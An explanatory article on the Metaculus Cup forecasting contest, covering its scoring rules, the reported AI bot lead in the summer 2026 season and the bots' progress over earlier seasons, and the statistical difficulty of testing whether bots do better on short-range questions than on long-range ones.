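# Short-range and long-range questions in AI's 2026 Metaculus Cup win

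## How does the Metaculus Cup work?

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest in which people and AI systems assign probabilities to events in the news and earn points once the outcomes are known. It runs on Metaculus, a website founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin that collects forecasts from thousands of participants. According to a September 2026 report, AI systems won that year's summer season. They did best on questions that would be resolved soon, while top human forecasters kept a lead on longer-range ones. Whether the contest can support such a claim depends on who competes, how long questions stay open, and what earns points.

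Metaculus asks participants for the probability of an outcome, combines their answers, and keeps a record of how accurate each person has been. It is not a prediction market, where participants buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the probability.

### The season

The Metaculus Cup grew out of the Quarterly Cup, a shorter and smaller contest that had 42 questions and 617 participants in the first quarter of 2025, by Metaculus's count. Metaculus announced three four-month seasons a year for the new Cup, in spring, summer and fall. Staff post an average of four new questions every Friday, which would come to about 70 a season, and open them to forecasts the following Monday. They add more when news breaks. Many questions close well before the season ends, and some stay open throughout.

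Metaculus divides a $5,000 prize pool between accurate forecasters and the writers of the ten best comments. The format was much the same in 2026. Metaculus (2026) lists the fall Cup as running from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027, with new questions each week and the same $5,000 pool. The pool grows by $2,500 if the participants' combined forecast beats that of a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

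Under Metaculus's competition rules (2025), entry is free and generally open to anyone aged 13 or over, with one entry per person. People may use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions, so a human entry can rely heavily on a language model. Automated accounts cannot win prizes unless a contest's rules allow it, and the Cup's do not. In May 2026, Metaculus (2026) recommended the Cup to bot makers as a way to compare their systems with people, but reminded them that bots could not win prize money.

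Bots still appear in the same ranking as everyone else, so a bot can finish first in the Cup without winning any of the money. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the summer leaderboard of August 20, which lists bots and people together.

### From opening to resolution

Each question has an opening date, a closing date and a date by which Metaculus expects to know the answer. The question's lifetime is the time between its opening and its scheduled closing. During that time, participants can revise their forecasts as often as they like, and each forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. Afterwards, the site's administrators resolve the question by checking events against the written criteria and recording the answer. They resolve it as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording didn't provide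 for them. Ambiguous and annulled questions are not scored.

One 2026 question, Metaculus' *What percentage of seats will Prosperity win*, was about Ethiopia's June 1 general election and attracted 101 forecasters. The answer was a number, so each forecaster spread probability over a range of percentages. On June 21 the election board announced that the ruling Prosperity Party had won 438 of 486 seats (Oelofse, 2026, *Ruling party in Ethiopia secures 90% of seats in parliament*), or 90.1%. The question's wording mattered because the percentage depends on whether the total includes seats in the 46 constituencies that were due to hold no election.

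Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a single probability. In November 2026 the front page of Metaculus showed "Will Vladimir Putin visit the United States in December 2026?", with 87 forecasters and a combined estimate of 10%, which had moved 6 points within the week. If Putin visited, the question would resolve as Yes that day, but it could not resolve as No until the month ended. This difference in timing affects the scoring.

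The 10% is a Community Prediction, the median of participants' current forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. It excludes bots by default. It is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters because their errors partly cancel. Metaculus hides it when a question opens so that early forecasts don't influence later ones and nobody can do well by copying it. In the Quarterly Cup of early 2025, the hidden period lasted three to seven days. Metaculus still used a hidden period in 2026. On the same November front page, 83 people had already forecast whether Ukraine would control the town of Dobropillia on December 31, and the Community Prediction was not due to appear for another three days.

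### Bots, Pro Forecasters and superforecasters

A bot is an automated forecaster, usually a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that searches for information and submits probabilities. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the scaffold as software that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process.

Some scaffolds are very simple. The bots that Metaculus runs for comparison do one internet search, give the results to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines, repeat the forecast five times and submit a combination of the five. Under this prompt, which was still in use in spring 2026, the model writes down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes, before giving a probability. More elaborate scaffolds run several kinds of research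 in parallel. The scaffold for GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, also takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve a question.

Pro Forecasters are people whom Metaculus pays to forecast and chooses for their track records and how clearly they explain their reasoning. "Superforecaster" is an older title for people who proved exceptionally accurate in the political scientist Philip Tetlock's tournaments, or whom Good Judgment, the company that followed from those tournaments, has since identified. The word normally means a person, but Alexander also applies it to AI systems.

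The Cup is open to both experts and complete beginners, and Metaculus recommends it to newcomers as a place to learn. Finishing ahead of this mixed field is a different achievement from beating a selected team of Pro Forecasters.

### How forecasts earn points

The current tournament scoring dates from March 2024, and Metaculus still published it in late August 2026, at the end of the summer season. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, everything starts from the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

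log score = ln(*p*)

A forecast of 100% on the correct answer would score 0. Lower probabilities score below zero, with −0.22 for 80%, −1.61 for 20%, and −4.61 for 1%. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which keeps the worst loss finite. For numeric questions, it replaces *p* with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value.

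With a logarithmic score, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *r*, the expected score is *q* ln(*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*). Its derivative, *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), equals zero exactly when *r* = *q*. Exaggerating a 99% forecast to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

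The Cup then compares forecasters with one another. A peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and the log scores of the others on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the other forecasters)

A positive peer score means that the forecaster did better than the others on average. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, because whatever one forecaster gains against another, the other loses.

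Metaculus illustrates the calculation with a question that stays open for five days and resolves Yes. Alex forecasts 80% on the first day and never changes it. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws at the end of day 3. Cedar joins on day 2 with 20%.

On day 2 all three have active forecasts, with log scores of −0.223 for Alex, −0.511 for Bailey and −1.609 for Cedar. Alex is ahead of Bailey by 0.288 and of Cedar by 1.386. Alex's average lead is 0.837, which gives a peer score of +83.7 for the day. Bailey trails Alex by 0.288 but leads Cedar by 1.099, and the average of the two gives a score of +40.5. Cedar trails both and gets −124.2. If the question had resolved No, the same forecasts would have given Alex −104, Bailey 0 and Cedar +104.

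| Forecaster | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Score for the question | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex (80%) | +28.8 | +83.7 | +83.7 | +138.6 | +138.6 | +94.7 | 100% |
| Bailey (60%) | −28.8 | +40.5 | +40.5 | 0 | 0 | +10.5 | 60% |
| Cedar (20%) | 0 | −124.2 | −124.2 | −138.6 | −138.6 | −105.1 | 80% |

The question's score is the average over its lifetime, here the sum of the five days divided by five. (Metaculus rounds each day's share before adding, which gives 96, 10 and −106.) In practice the site uses exact times, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts for one twenty-fourth of a day. A forecaster who revises promptly after news therefore has an advantage over one who checks in once a week.

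A peer score depends on who else is forecasting, so Alex's score rises on day 4 even though Alex has done nothing. Bailey has left, and only Cedar's poor forecast remains for comparison.

Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast. Before March 2024, the rules multiplied the score by coverage. Now, days without a forecast count as zero in the average instead, as shown in the table, so anyone who expects to do better than the field loses points by starting late.

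The time after an early resolution also scores zero, and every scheduled day counts equally. If the same question had been due to close after ten days but resolved at the end of day 5, Alex's score would fall from 94.7 to 47.3. The rule stops forecasters from exploiting questions like the one about Putin's visit, though it looks unfair to someone who was right. Only a Yes can end that question early, so without the rule someone could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at the start and switching to a low figure towards the end, when No becomes the likely answer.

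Metaculus ranks forecasters by their total peer score across all the season's questions, counting a skipped question as zero. It sometimes gives a question less weight when its answer is closely tied to the answer to another question. Prize money is proportional to the square of the total, so a forecaster with 600 points receives four times as much as one with 300. Forecasters with negative totals receive no prize money.

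Metaculus ranks forecasters by total score because an average over a few questions can depend heavily on luck. In its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus found that one bot in 41st place had an average good enough for the top five, but had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. The drawback is that a forecaster who averages +8 on 70 questions (560 points) finishes ahead of one who averages +20 on 20 questions (400 points). First place in the Cup therefore depends on answering many questions as well as on accuracy, which favors a program that doesn't tire.

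### Measures for comparing bots with people

Researchers who want to compare accuracy alone often use a spot peer score, which applies the peer-score formula at one moment and ignores later revisions. On the main site, that moment is normally when the Community Prediction becomes visible; in the bot tournaments, it is when the question closes. If the score were taken on day 2 of the example, Alex's spot peer score would be 100 × (0.288 + 1.386) / 2 = +83.7.

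A head-to-head score is a spot peer score between two participants, who can be individuals or teams. Suppose Alex gives Yes a probability of 80% and Bailey gives it 60%. Alex scores 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.60) = +28.8 when the question resolves Yes, and 100 × ln(0.20 / 0.40) = −69.3 when it resolves No. A score of zero means the two were equally accurate. An average of −20 on yes-or-no questions means that a participant typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the opponent did. Wilson (2026) used this measure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* to compare bots with Pro Forecasters.

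Much of the research outside Metaculus uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. If Alex forecasts 80% and the question resolves Yes, the score is (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. Researchers average this over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. The Brier score doesn't compare forecasters with each other, so everyone gets good scores on an easy set of questions. It also penalizes extreme errors less than the log score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9.

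Accuracy on yes-or-no questions has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of many events, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without discrimination, the ability to tell which events will happen. About 80% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025 resolved No. In a set of 100 questions with that proportion, 20 would resolve Yes and 80 would resolve No. A forecaster who answers 20% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster gives 80% to 20 questions, of which 16 resolve Yes, and 5% to the other 80,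 of which 4 resolve Yes. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, so the improvement in Brier score to 0.07 comes entirely from discrimination.

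## What was reported about the summer 2026 Cup?

The Economist covered the Metaculus Cup on September 16, 2026, under the headline "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters". In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited that article to support the statement that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions". An outright AI win in the summer season is a stronger result than the headline describes, because a bot can beat some of the best forecasters without finishing first.

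### The standings on August 20

De Neufville reproduced an interim leaderboard from August 20, about a week before the fall Cup opened. Later questions could still have changed the order.

| Place on August 20 | Entrant | Bot or person | Total peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
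| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places that week, including three of the top five. Ben Shindel (benshindel) was second but on course for the largest prize, because bots cannot win prize money.

Laertes led Shindel by 40 points, a gap that a single question can produce. Suppose one forecaster stays at 90% and another at 60% for the whole time a yes-or-no question is open. If the answer is Yes, the first scores about 40 points more than the second, since 100 × ln(0.90 / 0.60) = 40.5. Alexander said a season usually has about fifty questions, and over that many, a 40-point lead averages 0.8 points per question.

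De Neufville wrote before the season ended, and Alexander's November essay doesn't include a final table, the number of entrants or the name of the winning bot. If a bot did win, laertes is the most likely one, because it was 104 points ahead of the next bot, cassi, with little time left.

In July, Alexander reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. A bot's win that summer would have surprised most of them, but it would have been only weak evidence that they were wrong, because events with a 15% probability happen about one time in seven. The forecast would still have scored badly under the Cup's rules, which give a 15% forecast a log score of −1.90 if the event happens and −0.16 if it does not.

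### Who built the leading bots?

Most of the best-known forecasting bots come from startups that specialize in forecasting. Alexander names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen as examples. He estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the startups' bots.

ManticAI is Mantic's entry. The name cassi matches that of Cassi, a developer that also competes on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. Cassi's high place in the Cup is consistent with that separate result.

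Neither de Neufville nor Alexander names the maker of laertes. This matters for interpreting the result, because a bot can reach first place through a better language model, more thorough research or more frequent updates, and its rank alone does not show which of these was responsible.

Preseen has the most public history of the group, partly because its backers advertise it. The investor South Park Commons traces the company to a developer named Theo, who built a forecasting tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 but abandoned it because of its mathematical errors. He returned to the idea in 2025. Before Preseen was a company, he turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Trading profits are a poor measure of forecasting accuracy, though. Alexander points out that a program can check and trade on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need several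 hours to find one mispriced market and several more to decide on a bet.

According to South Park Commons, Preseen's bot finished first of 164 in Metaculus's bot tournament in fall 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it won Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance. South Park Commons calls this the first time a bot had beaten a field of humans to win a Metaculus tournament. By that account, a bot had already beaten people before the summer Cup, which was broader and also included questions on politics and world events.

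### How bots placed in earlier seasons

The best bot's rank in the Cup improved in each season for which there is a reported placing.

| Cup | Best-placed bot | Maker | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in June 2025 | A bot using OpenAI's o1 | Metaculus | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic's bot | Mantic | 8th |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic's bot | Mantic | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen's bot | Preseen | 3rd |
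| Summer 2026 | laertes (on August 20) | Not named | 1st (interim) |

Mantic placed eighth of 549 contestants in summer 2025, the first time a bot had reached the top ten, according to a news account in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs its comparisons of bots and people, advised readers to take the result "with a grain of salt", saying that the contest had only 60 questions and that most of the contestants were amateurs.

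Wilson argues that luck matters in a tournament of 60 questions, because a few surprising outcomes can move a forecaster many places up or down. He also argues that finishing ahead of 541 others is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who forecasts a few questions and loses interest will usually end up well down the table. He considers the meaningful comparison to be with the small number of skilled people who keep forecasting all season.

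Metaculus's own bot was simpler than Mantic's. It combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with AskNews, a news search service, and finished 37th of 551 that summer, according to Wilson's *AI forecasting in 2026*. It placed 29 spots below Mantic's bot, which suggests that a specialized scaffold helped, though one season is too little data to measure by how much.

Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs a forecasting initiative at the research organization RAND, pointed out in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours account that human forecasters would need months to make even a first forecast on all the topics and regions that RAND follows. Even a bot that only came close to good human forecasters would be useful for that work. De Neufville was more skeptical in 2025, when he judged that even the strongest language models could not match top human forecasters on social and political questions.

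Mantic's bot rose to fourth in the fall 2025 Cup, which ended in January 2026. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Wilson reviewed evidence from the Cup and elsewhere and concluded that bots were better than the general public, competitive with active forecasters, and still worse than the best forecasters.

By spring 2026 the field had grown to 1,283 entrants, more than double the previous summer's number. People took first and second place, and Preseen's bot came third. Questions included who would win Nepal's elections and whether the United States would attack Iran. South Park Commons stressed that the bot had finished ahead of some of the best human forecasters alive. Alexander thought the order of the top three meant little, because every forecasting contest involves a lot of luck, and he called people and AI "in a statistical dead heat". A few top human forecasters told him they were no longer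 confident of beating the bots.

The early summer standings supported his point about luck. By July, Preseen's bot had dropped from third to 40th. Four of spring's top ten were in the top ten again: the human forecasters Shindel and MarcosO, along with manticAI and laertes. Alexander compared the two men to John Henry, the railroad worker of American folklore who narrowly beat a steam drill in a contest and then dropped dead.

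The sequence from 25th to first makes progress look smoother than it was for any one system, because each figure is the place of that season's best bot. The best of several entrants is often lucky as well as good. As the number of capable bots grows, at least one of them is more likely to finish near the top, even if none has improved.

Mantic's record is better evidence because it covers one company's bot over four Cups. The bot placed eighth in summer 2025, fourth that fall and in the top ten in spring 2026, and it was fifth on August 20. Luck could explain one of those results, but probably not four in a row. The placings suggest that at least one bot had been forecasting at about the level of the Cup's top human forecasters for a year, regardless of who won the summer Cup.

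De Neufville changed his mind during that year. In August 2026 he wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance and could "no longer be easily dismissed". He has worked with Preseen, which gives him a stake in the matter, but he described the recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions" and did not think they proved that bots were as good as human forecasters.

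His caution also applies to a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which Alexander quotes. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those people work in teams. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, so skilled people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. A bot's narrow win over individual entrants would not contradict this prediction. The closest test of it that summer was a separate contest between a team of ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson reported that the teams' results were too close to tell which was better.

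### The claim about short and long range

The other claim in the September report was that bots did best on short-term questions while top human forecasters still led on long-range ones. This claim is much harder to trace than the win. Alexander cites The Economist's article for AI's overall performance on traditional questions and does not divide the Cup's questions by how far in the future their outcomes were. Neither does de Neufville, who wrote while the season was still running.

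Metaculus was no more specific in its publicity. On August 10 it posted a remark, which de Neufville reproduces, by Kevin Roose on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. Roose said that AI systems were now better than people at predicting the future "in some cases," but the post did not specify which.

When these writers do say what bots are good and bad at, they mostly don't divide questions into short-range and long-range. In July, Alexander divided forecasting by subject. He thought the best people and the best bots were too close to separate with confidence, but if forced to guess, he would have put bots very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead in everything else. De Neufville's list of bots' weaknesses includes web pages they cannot read, mistakes with probability, overconfidence and missed connections, but not distant questions.

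Alexander comes close to the claim in one passage of his July essay. He writes that forecasters have been tested heavily on questions such as who will win the next election or whether two countries will go to war within a year, but that there is less data on "long-term, society-wide, and truly weird events". His example of a long-term question is how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades. He notes the lack of evidence but does not say that people have done better than bots on such questions.

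He also asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems a long-range question, whether the rate of colds in the United States would fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's answer was 7% and Preseen's was 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The three forecasts are close, but they would all be wrong if they relied on the same mistaken assumption, and nobody can score them until 2040.

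On another question, Alexander trusted his own judgment over the bots'. He asked for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system put it at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, suspected the question was too different from the ones where forecasters had proved themselves. He admitted that this looked bad, since he was rejecting the bots' forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. His reaction shows how someone can believe people are better at distant or unusual questions before any results support this.

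The claim's meaning therefore depends heavily on what "long-range" refers to. A Cup season lasts four months, so if the claim is about the Cup, it compares questions that resolve within days or weeks with questions that take a few months at most. If it is about forecasting in general, "long-range" could mean years or decades, and the Cup has no such questions. In their accounts, Alexander and de Neufville neither define the cut-off between short and long nor break down anyone's summer scores by lead time. Without that information, readers cannot check the claim against the Cup's results or tell whether it was calculated from the scores or was someone's impression of them.

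## Can the Cup's results separate short-range from long-range skill?

Only a question from the first week of a Cup season can stay open for the full four months, and one that opens halfway through can stay open for about nine weeks at most. If new questions open at a steady rate, their average lifetime is also at most about nine weeks. By comparison, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021) uses "medium range" for forecasts one to ten years ahead.

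Within a season, "short versus long" can mean comparing late forecasts with early ones on the same question, or questions with short lifetimes with those with long ones. It can also mean comparing the Cup's questions with ones that will take years to resolve. Bots could do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

### Early and late forecasts on one question

Metaculus might ask on September 1 whether two governments will sign a trade agreement by December 31. A forecast on September 2 is made almost four months before the deadline, and a forecast on December 30 is made one day before it. Nearly everyone should be more accurate in December, because they know more by then. To separate short-range from long-range skill, we therefore need to know whether the gap in accuracy between bots and people changes as the deadline approaches.

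A researcher could compare short-range and long-range skill by scoring bots' and people's forecasts as they stood 100 days, 30 days and 3 days before a question's deadline. The scores would show whether people lose an early lead. Because the question is the same each time, its subject cannot explain a change in the gap between bots and people.

The Cup's leaderboard can't separate short-range from long-range skill, because it averages each score over the question's whole lifetime. A bot that forecast poorly in September and very well in December could get the same score as a person who was fairly good throughout. Separating the two skills requires each participant's dated forecasts. A commenter on Dillon's essay noted that Metaculus gives user-level data to researchers who ask for it.

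Even with those data, sorting forecasts by the time until the question actually resolved can create a false pattern. Say that on one day a forecaster gives a 20% probability to each of ten events that could happen at any time in the next 16 weeks. Two of them happen in week 4, and those questions resolve Yes immediately. The other eight resolve No at the deadline. The forecaster was perfectly calibrated. But the two Yes questions count as four-week forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.64, and the eight No questions count as 16-week forecasts, with a score of 0.04, which makes the forecaster seem far better at long range.

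Sorting questions by when they resolved would also distort a comparison between bots and people. If bots tended to give lower probabilities than people, they would look worse on questions that resolved early and better on those that ran to the deadline. Sorting by the deadline, which everyone knows when the question opens, avoids the problem.

### Short and long questions

Comparing short-lived questions with long-lived ones is easier, because it requires only each forecaster's score on each question. But the results are also easier to misread, because people tend to ask different things about next week than about the end of the year. The two groups can therefore differ in subject, difficulty, and how often the answer is Yes.

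Dillon's data show how large these differences can be. Most of the data came from PredictionBook, a hobbyist website that opened in 2008, where people recorded predictions and any user could judge the outcome. Dillon collected 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users and grouped them by the time between prediction and resolution. The long-range forecasts were more accurate than the short-range ones.

| Time to resolution | Predictions | Brier score | Score expected with perfect calibration | Difference |
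|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The fourth column shows the Brier score these forecasts would have received if events had happened exactly as often as the forecasters said. It depends only on how close the forecasts were to 0% or 100%. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, and one who always says 90% can expect 0.09.

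The Brier score improved by 0.022 from the shortest range to the longest, and the expected score improved by 0.020, so almost all of the gain came from more extreme forecasts. The difference between the two scores hardly changed, so by this measure the forecasters were about as well calibrated at long range as at short range. The long-range questions were probably ones on which it was safer to be confident. In the samples behind Dillon's calibration charts, about 27% of the forecasts made within a year of resolution gave a probability under 10%, compared with about 44% of those made more than five years ahead.

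Another possible explanation is that better forecasters answered the distant questions. Users who made only one prediction had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than saying 50% every time, while users with more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153. A modest change in the mix of users could have produced the whole effect. Dillon checked the mix at each range and found no differences that looked big enough to matter.

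On Metaculus, by contrast, longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Dillon used the Community Prediction on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions and found a Brier score of 0.151 within a year of resolution and just under 0.17 at longer ranges. Unlike in the PredictionBook comparison, a long-lived question often appears in a long-range group early on and in the short-range group near its end. The result therefore partly compares early and late forecasts on the same questions, where the earlier ones should be less accurate.

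Dillon attributes the PredictionBook result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Forecasts on any one question can be less accurate the further they are from its resolution, even though long-range questions are easier overall. As evidence, Dillon cites an earlier analysis in which forecasts on the same question generally improved as its resolution approached, on both PredictionBook and Metaculus. In the same analysis, PredictionBook questions with longer lifetimes received better scores, while Metaculus showed no clear relationship between lifetime and accuracy.

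The effects were also tiny. Across all forecasts, the correlation between range and Brier score was about 0.02 on Metaculus and about -0.02 on PredictionBook, so range accounted for less than a tenth of a percent of the variation in scores on each site. With tens of thousands of forecasts, even a correlation that small can be statistically significant.

The Cup's peer scores solve part of this problem, because a question that is hard for everyone doesn't lower anyone's score. But they don't correct for bots being relatively stronger in some subjects than in others. Alexander guesses that bots are slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. If that is right, and the short-range questions were more often about finance, bots would look relatively better at short-range questions even if range itself made no difference.

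The following invented results show how. Each score is the bots' average head-to-head score against people, so a positive number means the bots did better.

| Question type | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | +8 (20 questions) | +12 (5 questions) |
| Politics | −12 (5 questions) | −8 (20 questions) |
| All questions | +4 (25 questions) | −4 (25 questions) |

In this example, the bottom row matches the reported claim that bots lead on short questions and people lead on long ones. Yet in both finance and politics, the bots do 4 points better on long questions than on short ones. The overall result reverses because most of the short questions are about finance and most of the long ones are about politics, where the bots do worse. A reader who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the bots are worse at long-range forecasting.

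Easy questions can also distort the comparison. If one forecaster gives 2% and another gives 4% to an event that doesn't happen, the first scores only 2 points more, although the second gave the event twice the probability. On an uncertain question, a forecaster who gives the correct answer 60% scores 18 points more than one who gives it 50%. If a season's long-range questions were mostly about unlikely events, bots and people could score almost the same on them because few of those events happened.

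Dillon recommends controlling for difficulty by grouping questions on common or similar topics. That requires agreement about which questions belong together, and even specialists disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute gave "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" as an example of a market question, one taken from a prediction platform. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that climate records can settle it, which makes it much like the questions the institute generates from datasets. Dividing a season of about fifty questions by both topic and range also leaves very few in each group.

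### Cup questions and questions years away

The Cup can offer only indirect evidence about skill on questions that resolve in several years. Dillon describes two ways to make up for the lack of long-range results. One is to forecast intermediate events that should be related to the distant outcome. The other is to assume that people who are well calibrated at short range will also do well at long range. Using a Cup ranking to decide whom to trust about 2035 relies on the second assumption.

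Dillon notes evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, which gives some support to the idea that it also carries over from short-range to long-range questions. But moving from elections to economics is different from moving from three months to ten years. Long-range forecasts also tend to go wrong together. Dillon gives the example of the pandemic, which probably affected many predictions made in 2015 on a wide range of topics. A forecaster could make hundreds of ten-year predictions today, wait a decade for the answers, and learn much less than they would from the same number of independent predictions.

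*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions that allowed a Brier score for forecasts made five years before resolution. That number will have grown as older questions resolved, but none of the language models now competing in the Cup can have a five-year record, because none existed five years ago. In November 2026, Alexander left it to future research to determine how far AI forecasters' success "decays" on less traditional kinds of questions.

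### How many questions would it take?

Even if someone had matched the Cup's short and long questions by subject, one season would probably contain too few of them to separate short-range from long-range skill. The more scores vary from question to question, the more questions are needed. A bot can be better than its opponents on average and still lose heavily on many individual questions.

Nobody appears to have published this variation for the Cup, but Metaculus provided enough information to estimate it for another contest, the comparison of bots and Pro Forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. The Pro team answered 96 questions, of which 93 counted towards the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the bot team's average score extended about 8.6 points on either side. For a sample of that size, the interval is about 1.99 times the standard error, which is the standard deviation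 divided by the square root of the number of questions:

8.6 ≈ 1.99 × *s* / √93, so *s* ≈ 42

The standard deviation, *s*, measures how far scores on single questions typically fall from the average. Here it was about 42 points, twice the Pro team's average lead.

Suppose that a Cup season has 25 short questions and 25 long ones, with the same variation. A researcher calculates, for each group, the bots' average lead over people and subtracts one average from the other. The standard error of that difference is 42 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 11.9 points. For the researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference has to be about 2.86 times the standard error, or 34 points.

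That would be a huge effect. For example, bots would have to lead by 17 points on short questions and trail by 17 on long ones. In Wilson's summer 2026 comparison of the teams, the Pros led by an average of only 0.26 points.

The calculation also assumes an even split between short and long questions, which is the most favorable case. Long questions may be scarce. With 40 short questions and 10 long ones, the difference would have to exceed 40 points. It would have to be larger still if questions depend on the same events, because several questions about one war provide less information than the same number about unrelated subjects.

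The 42-point figure comes from two teams that forecast for a short time, with one score taken at the end, and the Cup's results could be more or less variable. Averaging over each question's lifetime should reduce the variation somewhat, but most of the Cup's entrants are individuals, whose forecasts are usually less steady than a team's combined forecast.

Results from spring 2026 suggest how widely the standard deviation could vary. In Metaculus's comparison of that season's teams, the confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, which implies a standard deviation of only about 18 points. For the individual Pros and bots near the top of the same comparison, the published intervals imply about 30 to 50 points. The table shows how much this difference matters.

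| Standard deviation per question | Difference detectable with 25 short and 25 long questions | Questions needed in each group to detect a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 15 points | about 50 |
| 30 points | 24 points | about 140 |
| 42 points | 34 points | about 280 |

A 10-point difference would matter in practice, but detecting it would take about 560 questions if variation is at its highest level. At 50 to 70 questions a season and three seasons a year, that is roughly three or four years of Cups, during which the bots would change completely. At the lowest level of variation, about two seasons would be enough. A researcher with the Cup's individual forecasts could therefore make the test much more practical by combining several bots into one team and several people into another to reduce the variation.

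### Luck and the size of the field

The September claim was also about winners and top forecasters, who could be identified only from the results, so part of their lead was probably luck.

*AI forecasting in 2026* counted 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions in the spring 2026 Cup. If 50 such regular forecasters were equally skilled and their scores had a standard deviation of 30 points per question, their totals over 50 questions would have a standard deviation of about 212 points. On average, the luckiest would finish about 480 points above the group's mean. The real forecasters are not equally skilled, but the calculation shows roughly how much luck could matter in the summer standings of August 20, when only 128 points separated first place from fifth.

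Luck matters even more when someone splits the results into short and long questions and looks for the leaders in each group. Averages over fewer questions are more extreme, and the side with more entrants has more chances of an extremely good one.

In a hypothetical field, 45 people and 5 bots each answer 40 short questions and 10 long ones, again with a standard deviation of 30 points per question. The people are all equally skilled, and every bot is 7 points better than they are on both kinds of question. On the short questions, the best person scores about 10 points above the human average through luck. The best bot gains about 5 or 6 points from luck on top of its 7, so it leads the best person by about 2. On the long questions, the best person gains about 21 points from luck and the best bot gains 11, so the best person leads by about 3.

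In the example, the bots' real advantage is the same at both ranges, yet a journalist could accurately report that the top bot won on short questions and the top human forecaster won on long ones. The best person comes out ahead on long questions because there are nine times as many people as bots and only ten long questions. Comparing the average of all regular human forecasters with the average of all the bots would avoid this error, as would choosing the top forecasters by their results in an earlier season.

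A bot's rank can change considerably when it is scored on fewer questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, Mantic's bot finished fourth among 173 bots on all 297 questions, but ninth among bots on the 99 that the Pros also answered.

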